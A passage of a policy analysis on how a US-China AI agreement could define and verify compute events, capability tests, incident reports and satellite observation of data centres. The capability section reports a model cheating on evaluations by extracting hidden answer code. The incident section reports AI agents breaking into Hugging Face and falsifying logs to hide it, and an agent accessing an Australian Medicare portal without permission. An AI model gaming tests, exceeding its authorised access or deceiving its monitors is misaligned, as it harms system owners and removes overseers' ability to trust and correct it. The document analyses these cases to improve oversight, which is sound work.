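The reference case needs this kind of aggregation rule, or a series of companies could pass the threshold without anyone declaring anything. If one trains a model with 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP and two others each add 1.9 × 10^25 in turn, the total is 1.03 × 10^26, though neither addition reaches a third of the original. The solution is to attach a running total to each set of parameters. Whoever trains the model further adds to that total, and developers must pass it on when they sell or release a model. A compute event then occurs when a developer does any of the following,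 whichever comes first:

- approves a training plan whose upper estimate takes the running total past 10^26 FLOP
- approves an extension, a resumed run or a merger that would have the same effect
- finds from its logs that the total has passed 10^26 FLOP without a declaration

The first two require 14 days' notice before the work begins or continues, and the third requires an immediate report. The wait is especially important for mergers, because averaging the parameters of ten finished models takes so little computation that a laboratory could do it within hours of deciding to.

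A running total would also make trivial changes reportable. Once a model above 10^26 FLOP was public, anyone who fine-tuned it on a few documents would produce another model above the threshold. The treaty could exempt a second developer until its additions reached a tenth of the compute used to produce the last declared version. That would exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which adds around 1 per cent, but include post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's. All additions since that version would have to count towards the tenth, so that developers could not avoid reporting a large change by dividing it into small steps.

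### What a declaration should contain

The European Commission asks developers to give their compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues want enough detail for a regulator to repeat the calculation. Their list covers the chips for each phase, expected utilisation, number format, shortest and longest planned durations, and a timeline with milestones. They cite Meta's Llama 3 report as an example of the technical detail required, although it lacks a training timeline and full information about the data.

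For the reference case, a declaration could contain the following fields.

| Field | What a verifier can later compare with it |
|---|---|
| Developer and partners | Partners' notices and contracts with cloud companies |
| Starting parameters and their running total | Declarations for earlier models |
| Number and type of chips | Purchase, rental and inventory records |
| Sites and network connections | Each site's size, power supply and equipment |
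| Start date, with earliest and latest end dates | Job logs and periods of heavy power use |
| Expected utilisation | Speeds measured in trial runs and in the run itself |
| Number format | Training settings and the peak speed used in the estimate |
| Active, total and frozen parameters | The finished model and its training settings |
| Training tokens and sequence lengths | Data records and training logs |
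| Compute estimate, range and method | A recalculation from the other fields, then the final total |

The fields also limit one another. Suppose that the example laboratory declares 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × 500 × 10^9 × 40 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

close to the 1.23 × 10^26 from its chips. If it declared 80 days of training instead of 120, the chips would need about 59 per cent utilisation to do the same work. That is near the top of the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent, and a verifier would have reason to ask how the laboratory expected to achieve it.

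Consistent figures do not prove that a declaration is true, because a developer can invent figures that agree with each other. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own estimates will not detect fraudulent reporting. Verifiers also need evidence from outside the declaration.

Even an honest forecast will still differ somewhat from the result, so developers should file an amendment when the number of chips, the end date or the compute estimate moves outside the declared range. They should also file a final report with actual chip hours when training ends. Without amendments, a state could declare a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and let it grow to 5 × 10^26 before its rival learned of the increase.

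### How much to reveal in advance

A declaration contains information that developers normally protect. Erben and colleagues consider architecture and dataset size more sensitive than hardware use. The European Commission makes developers submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform designed to keep them confidential. The hardware fields are also sensitive between rival states, because a foreign intelligence service can use the site and start date to work out where an important model will be and when to try to steal it.

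The two states could release the fields in stages. Before training, the joint secretariat would receive details of the chips, sites, dates and compute range. It would receive the parameter and token counts only after completion, when it could compare them with the finished model. Until then it would rely on a hardware-based estimate, and a developer might adjust the later figures to fit. To make that harder, each developer could deposit a sealed copy of its full plan before training starts, for the secretariat to open when the run ends.

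Moving the declaration earlier, to infrastructure planning, would provide up to a year's warning, but the developer would know little more by then than how much compute will be available. The example cluster could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at the same utilisation, so its owner would have to declare it whatever the chips were for, which would in effect make the requirement a rule on computing capacity.

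## Capability events and incidents as reportable events

A rival state learns from a compute event that a large training run is planned or under way, but nothing about what the finished model can do or has already done. Two other kinds of reportable event provide that information. A capability event occurs when a measured result on a specified test passes a stated level. An incident occurs when an AI system causes harm or takes an unauthorized action.

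A compute event, a capability event and an incident can each happen without the others. A small model with good post-training might pass the capability test although its training compute was far below the threshold, and a model too weak to pass might still cause an incident. The events also differ in who holds the evidence. The developer holds the plans and chip records for a compute event and usually runs the tests for a capability event. After an incident, the victim often has its own records, so an outsider can sometimes check the developer's account.

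### One model, three time horizons

The research organisation METR measures an AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

In June, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

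| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a treaty required notice of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's standard rule and far above it under the other two rules.

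The standard rule suits a test of honest problem-solving better than it suits a warning system, because a model that cheats more gets a lower score, even though finding a flaw in the test takes skill. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a developer that wanted a low score might get one by encouraging cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts is no better, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. A treaty could require evaluators to fix the flaw and repeat the attempt, and to report the result under both scoring rules until then.

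Choosing a scoring rule would not remove the statistical uncertainty. The interval from 5 to 40 hours includes the hypothetical 24-hour threshold, and tasks of up to a day can't reliably measure a horizon of several days. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This expert judgement is sensible, but a rival government could not confirm it by rerunning the test.

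### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, carries out the model's actions and manages its memory. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes AI benchmarks, uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

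ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. If a capability event were defined as a score of 80 per cent, Astra would therefore reach it only with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

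More reasoning did not always raise the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent at the "none" reasoning setting but 17.5 per cent at "low". Spending was also hard to predict, with the best Standard run costing about $26,000 and the best Provider Adapter run about $19,000. If a treaty capped spending at $20,000 for the whole test, no Standard run would qualify, but four of the six Provider Adapter runs would, all with scores above 98 per cent.

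ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with features its developer built for it. The second use matters more for a warning between states, because a government would presumably use a model with the best software available. The parties would need to update the harness as software improved, which would make scores from different years harder to compare.

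Journalists have already compared results from different harnesses. Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In July, OpenAI had described a similar effect from retaining reasoning and condensing conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model can therefore pass a capability level without further training.

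### Fixing the test

For the reference case, the definition of a capability event would have to include the whole test procedure.

| Element | What the parties must fix |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The task set, who may see it, and whether it includes tasks well above the reporting level |
| Tools | The harness, memory, internet access and ability to run code |
| Spending | The limit on cost or computation, and the number of attempts per task |
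| Scoring | What counts as success, how to treat cheating, and which end of the error range decides |
| Evaluator | Who runs the test, and who can stop publication |
| Model version | The exact parameters, reasoning setting and safeguards |

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

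1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent.

If a single success would be dangerous, the higher figure is the relevant one.

A perfect result is also stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. After the Hugging Face breach, described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. If a model stays within its limits in all of 20 attempts, its true rate of violations could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 attempts without a violation, the upper limit is 0.3 per cent. This kind of test measures a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, so a good score doesn't show that the model is incapable of an intrusion.

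The model version tested matters because safeguards can hide an ability. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. A treaty test would need similar access, because a thief or a government might remove the safeguards. Evaluators would also need to record a digital fingerprint of the parameters, or a developer could submit one model and use another.

Repeating a test is difficult if the tasks must stay secret. A developer that has seen the tasks can train its model on them, but a rival state cannot judge whether the test was fair without seeing them. The joint secretariat could keep a hidden set of tasks written by experts from both countries and replace part of it each year.

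It would also need the right to report results without permission. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

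A developer can avoid a capability event by not testing. The parties would need to make testing compulsory, for example for every model that caused a compute event, before the developer used the model internally. A new harness or a substantial round of post-training would require another test. Smaller models would need occasional tests too, or the rule would miss capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

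### Developers' own levels

Leading developers have written capability levels into their safety policies. When a model reaches one, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or limit the model's use. Few of these levels contain a number, so negotiators may find them hard to adopt.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, sets out two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In one, the model finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In the other, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how to decide that a system is hardened, so two evaluators could agree on what a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it was Critical.

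Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons have the same difficulty. CB-1 concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2 concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Evaluators can measure such help by comparing people who use the model with people who don't, on a harmless substitute task. If the people using the model completed 20 per cent more steps, the evaluators would still have to decide whether the help was significant.

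Anthropic and OpenAI both use numbers to define levels of research acceleration. Anthropic's level is roughly the point at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI set its Critical level for AI self-improvement at either a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or a fully automated researcher better than human scientists.

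| Level | Number | Who measures it | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | None | OpenAI | Partly, with agreed targets and a model without safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical in AI self-improvement | Fivefold speed-up, as one of two routes | OpenAI | Only with internal records |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | None | Anthropic | Partly, under tight security |
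| Anthropic, research acceleration | Twofold speed-up | Anthropic | Only with internal records |

A multiple such as two or five is only as exact as the measure of progress it is based on. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold. The adjustment is uncertain, because the halving time of five to 14 months that Ho and colleagues found implies an algorithmic gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. That range is wider than the twofold change Anthropic wants to detect.

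Evidence on acceleration is also mixed. The Washington think tank IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggests a new, higher trend in capabilities since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. If American and Chinese measurements diverged in the same way, neither state could show that the other had missed a reportable event.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

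A developer could also report how much of its research AI systems do, without waiting for progress to accelerate. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, which examined their request, proposes that companies publish figures on:

- changes in the number of human research staff and in the use of AI for research
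- computation spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed
- how often people review or intervene in each type of task
- the difference in capability between models in internal use and those available to the public
- the division of computation between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial use

IFP would keep these disclosures voluntary and impose legal duties only for risk management, incidents and related matters. It considers the commercial and security concerns manageable, since the leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the general technical facts. Voluntary figures would be a weak basis for a treaty, because a company could stop publishing them when they became most important.

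Any single percentage would need a careful definition. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks in a month. AI systems complete 80 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people complete 20 tasks that take 40 hours each. AI has done 80 per cent of the tasks but only 9 per cent of the work measured in human hours (80 of 880). A laboratory could also change the percentage of tasks done by AI by dividing its work into smaller or larger tasks.

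The share of experimental computation is easier to tie to physical records, since every experiment uses chips for a known time. An inspector would still need to know who designed each experiment, and often a person and an AI system will have designed it together. The frequency of human intervention is probably the most useful supplement, because the company's software can log it. But a researcher who approves every proposal without reading it would appear in the log as a human reviewer.

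The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would make some of this reportable. IFP quotes a provision covering internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", the ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research. Despite the bill's title, this is a capability event, because nothing has to go wrong for it to be reportable. The quoted provision does not quantify "materially". "Unprompted" is also a problem, because companies normally instruct their research agents. On a narrow reading, the provision would not cover a model that automated an entire laboratory when instructed to.

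### Incidents in law

Incident rules avoid the need to predict what a model might do, but lawmakers still have to decide how much harm makes an event reportable. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
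- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law defines "frontier model" by the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so an error in the compute count can also determine whether an accident is reportable.

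New York's RAISE Act was amended to be close to SB 53 and uses much the same definition, but with a shorter deadline. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", and a voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to state whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model.

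| Rule | Events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds listed above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same four kinds | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
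| EU code of practice | The same events and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incidents, including those from internal use | 72 hours |

The American laws focus on very large harm or physical injury. The EU's definition also covers violations of rights and damage to property, without setting a fixed amount. Only the code of practice lists cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, so it best fits the events of summer 2026.

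### Two cases from 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Reuters reporting that nearly 700 agents took part in the breach during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

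IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. This seems right for the first three kinds of critical safety incident, since there is no public sign of death, injury or damage approaching $1 billion. The fourth kind is less clear. If the falsified logs were part of OpenAI's own monitoring, the agents had deceived their developer, and the exercise would be exempt only if OpenAI had designed it to elicit that deception. Even if the exercise was not exempt, a lawyer could argue about whether the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. That question alone could have taken OpenAI much of a 15-day deadline.

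Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or by 25 July. It is uncertain whether this duty applied, because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market and the agents included unreleased models.

In the second case, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August, but the case was not reported until 10 September, 84 days after the event. Under a 72-hour rule, the report would have been late whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. Under a 15-day rule, it would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned on or after 26 August.

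The Medicare case probably falls outside the American definitions too, unless the agent deceived OpenAI in the way SB 53 describes. In the EU, a similar breach of a national health portal could count as a violation of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data. But that part of the definition refers to duties under EU law, which would not normally cover an Australian portal.

In both cases, the time before the developer knew mattered as much as the reporting deadline. OpenAI took a week to trace the July breach and at least six weeks to learn of the June one. All the rules in the table depend in some way on the developer's knowledge, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report late without breaking them. A deadline that runs from the event itself would be no better, since developers cannot report what they have not yet found. A treaty could instead require developers to review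 the logs of autonomous agents within a fixed time, such as seven days.

For the reference case, the parties could define an incident as any event in which an AI system enters, alters or disables a computer system without permission from that computer system's owner, or causes death, serious injury or major damage. The owner's permission has to be the test because OpenAI authorised the exercise in July but could not authorise access to Hugging Face. The developer would send a short notice within 72 hours of finding good evidence of an incident and a full report within 15 days. To avoid thousands of trivial notices, the parties could exclude access that exposed no private data and changed nothing.

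Victims should also be able to file notices. Hugging Face knew about the July breach before OpenAI had traced it, and if it had filed a notice, the secretariat could have asked every large developer to search its logs. Without notices from victims, a fall in reported incidents would be hard to interpret. METR similarly warns that fewer visible signs of misconduct in future models could mean that the models have learned to evade detection.

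### The US-China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments announced an agreement to establish the channel within a week.

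The US and China each published a one-sentence description of the channel, and neither defines an incident. The White House text refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese text to one for "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The difference in terms could cause trouble in a treaty, because no incident so far would involve superintelligence in the stricter sense that many experts use.

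Bessent's later description was slightly narrower. On 10 November, he spoke of a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

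Outside experts have suggested possible triggers. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on cases of severe physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closed a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover the Hugging Face breach, since Hugging Face is an American company, but not the Medicare case, because Australia is outside the arrangement. Chan's criterion probably wouldn't cover either incident.

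Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. At present, Washington could learn of a breach like the one in July from the press before any official received a notice. The channel also needs officials on both sides who will answer. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, recommends designating contact points, classifying incidents and establishing emergency procedures.

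China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release in the next round, which could help them agree on test procedures for capability events. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. As of early December, neither an outcome from that dialogue nor a definition of an incident appears to be public.

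## What remote observation shows, and how it differs from training compute

The declarations and notices described so far come mainly from developers and their governments. A rival state can also gather evidence without their cooperation, from satellite images, air pollution, public documents and trade data. Treaties call remote observation by states "national technical means". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence work among six main layers of verification but describes its effectiveness as unclear. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

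Seismic stations can record a nuclear test itself, but satellite images show only the building where a training run might be taking place. To estimate the run's FLOP from those images, an analyst has to make several assumptions, most of them about things nobody can see from outside.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation uses this to estimate the size of data centres. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and, in images with pixels of 30 cm or less, the fans on each unit. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products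 gives the capacity of each unit, and

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. According to Epoch AI, total facility power, which includes cooling, is 20 to 50 per cent higher than IT power, so an analyst who mistakes total facility power for IT power will overestimate the number of chips by the same percentage.

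For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit. Most estimates are less precise. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model's predictions have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence, and Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The comparison with reference values may overstate the model's accuracy on new sites, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data.

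Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external fans.

### Heat, moving fans and exhaust gas

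Cooling equipment shows how much computing a site could support, but not whether the site is running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary images are better for tracking construction than operations, because little changes on the outside once a data centre is complete.

Some signs of activity are visible in images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, dates the opening of one building to June 2025 partly because moving fans left coloured blurs in an image. In March 2026, water vapour above some of the cooling towers suggested that they were still working. Such signs show activity only on the day the image was taken and don't show how many chips were in use.

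Thermal images offer more direct evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run and need cooling constantly. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place but uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the unit was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but uniformly cold equipment is fairly strong evidence that a unit is not running. Estimating how heavily a warm site is being used would be more difficult.

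Drones need access to the airspace, so a rival state would have to rely on satellites. In December 2025, the thermal imaging company SatVu released a satellite image of a Bitcoin-mining site in Texas, taken at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). SatVu described the image as showing near-real-time activity, but according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite most likely took it in 2023. SatVu launched a new satellite in March 2026. There appears to be no public, independent test of how closely satellite heat readings follow a data centre's power use.

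Air pollution provides a better-tested measure of activity. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis run by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that observes the United States every hour. Single images are noisy, so they rotated each one to line up the wind direction and averaged two weeks of images at a time. They then subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived.

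Gauld and colleagues estimated the error by applying a similar method to seven power plants that continuously measure their own emissions. The satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, and the team corrected the Colossus 2 figures accordingly. The team first detected a plume there in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 ± 165 kg an hour, about 19 times the rate expected from the site's permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls.

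These results are good evidence that the turbines were running, and the team found signs that only part of the fleet was in use at times. The measurements are less useful for estimating how much computing the site did. Gauld and colleagues could not have detected emissions at the level the permit implied, so a site with clean turbines could run at full power unnoticed. A site supplied by a distant power station could too. Their figure of 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour cannot be used to work out the actual load, because they calculated it from the turbines' installed capacity. An analyst who used it to convert emissions back into power would just get that capacity again. A similar study in China would need a different satellite instrument.

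### Power connections and permits

A site can't draw more power than its grid connection and its own generators supply. At the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists report identified a third substation of about the same size in satellite images and inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. This estimate matched the utility's plans, but it depended on the published figure for the first substation. In some countries, including China, substations are often inside buildings, where satellite images can't show them.

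Permits for backup generators give another estimate of a site's power, because operators often install enough generators to run the whole site. Some install much less backup capacity, especially at the largest AI data centres, and a permit may describe a plan that later changes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources of different kinds, got between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and settled on 147 MW. Agreement among several sources is more convincing than any single source, but the highest figure here is still more than a third above the lowest.

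The two states in the reference case can also learn unequal amounts about each other from permits. American local governments often publish permits online, and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among its evidence. The evidence list for Huawei's Horinger site includes no such filings, although a local government announcement helped to date one building.

### Chip shipments

Sales and customs data measure how many chips a company or country has, not how many are at a particular site. Chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives estimates, most with a 90 per cent interval spanning a factor of about two. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted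 for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so the limit is far too loose for the reference case.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If these chips were as fast as H100s, 10,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 140,000 would perform 4.4 × 10^26. This range is too wide to show whether smuggled chips alone could support a reportable run. Epoch AI's newer estimate is somewhat higher, but each study's median falls within the other's range.

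That estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent through cloud services abroad, which American export rules generally allow. Ownership can also be misleading within a country, since most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of its data on chip owners.

| Signal | What it measures | Known error | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | IT power a site can support | Within a factor of 1.4 for 80 per cent of estimates | Type of chip, and whether the site is in use |
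| Moving fans, vapour and heat | Whether cooling is running | No published figure for power use | How many chips are working, and on what |
| Turbine exhaust | Nitrogen oxides from local gas turbines | About 19 per cent for the Colossus 2 average over several months | Power from other sources, and clean turbines |
| Power connections and permits | Maximum or planned supply | 139 to 190 MW for one building at Abilene | Actual use, and later changes to plans |
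| Chip sales and customs data | Stock of chips in a company or country | 90 per cent intervals that span a factor of about two | Where the chips are, and who uses them |

### From megawatts to FLOP

Suppose that satellite images put a site's IT power at 100 MW. An analyst in the other state can then estimate training compute in three steps:

1. Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip.
2. Computing capacity = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip.
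3. Training compute = computing capacity × seconds × utilisation × share of chips used for training.

The third step is the hardware-based formula with a term added for chips that do other work.

A reasonable round figure for power per chip, including its share of the server and network equipment, is 1.4 kW. The first Colossus site had a planned grid supply of 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW each, not counting its gas turbines. Colossus 2 needed nearly 1 GW for about 770,000 chips, or 1.3 kW each. At 1.4 kW per chip, 100 MW could run about 70,000 H100-class chips, though neither site's figure is specific to the H100.

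The H100's peak speed in 16-bit format is about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

It would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days and reach 2.2 × 10^26 in 90 days. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All as above | 90 days | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| IT power | 71 to 140 MW | 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^26 |
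| Chip type | Equivalent of 48,000 to 84,000 H100s | 1.5 to 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.2 or 4.3 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation | 20 to 60 per cent | 1.1 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Share of chips used for training | One-third to all | 0.7 to 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Duration | 30 to 180 days | 0.7 to 4.4 × 10^26 |

The range for chip type comes from Epoch AI's profiles of two sites. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW of IT power for computing capacity equal to that of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Google's Omaha site has 237 MW for capacity equal to that of 199,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. Some of the racks may also be empty. For Horinger's next building, Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 per cent will be in use.

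An analyst would get the higher figure for number format by applying a typical 16-bit utilisation to an 8-bit peak speed, the same mistake as in the DeepSeek-V3 example. This mistake is easy to make here because Epoch AI publishes computing capacity at 8-bit speed and counts each H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

If utilisation is between 20 and 60 per cent, and between a third and all of the chips are training, the 90-day total is between 0.4 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The same satellite picture is therefore consistent with a run well below the threshold and with one more than three times the threshold. Sharper images would mostly narrow the first two ranges in the table. They would reveal little about utilisation or number format, and they would not distinguish chips used for training from chips used to answer customers' questions.

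### Bounding the largest possible run

The same calculation is more useful for estimating the most training compute a site could have performed. A site with 20 MW of IT power holds about 14,000 H100s. If every chip is training at 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range, the site performs 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and would need at least another six weeks to pass 10^26.

This limit depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. With chips that efficient, the 20 MW site could perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A cautious analyst would have to assume the most efficient chips that the other state might have. Shipment data helps most here, because with good evidence that a state has no access to the newest chips, the analyst can set a lower limit for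 each of its sites.

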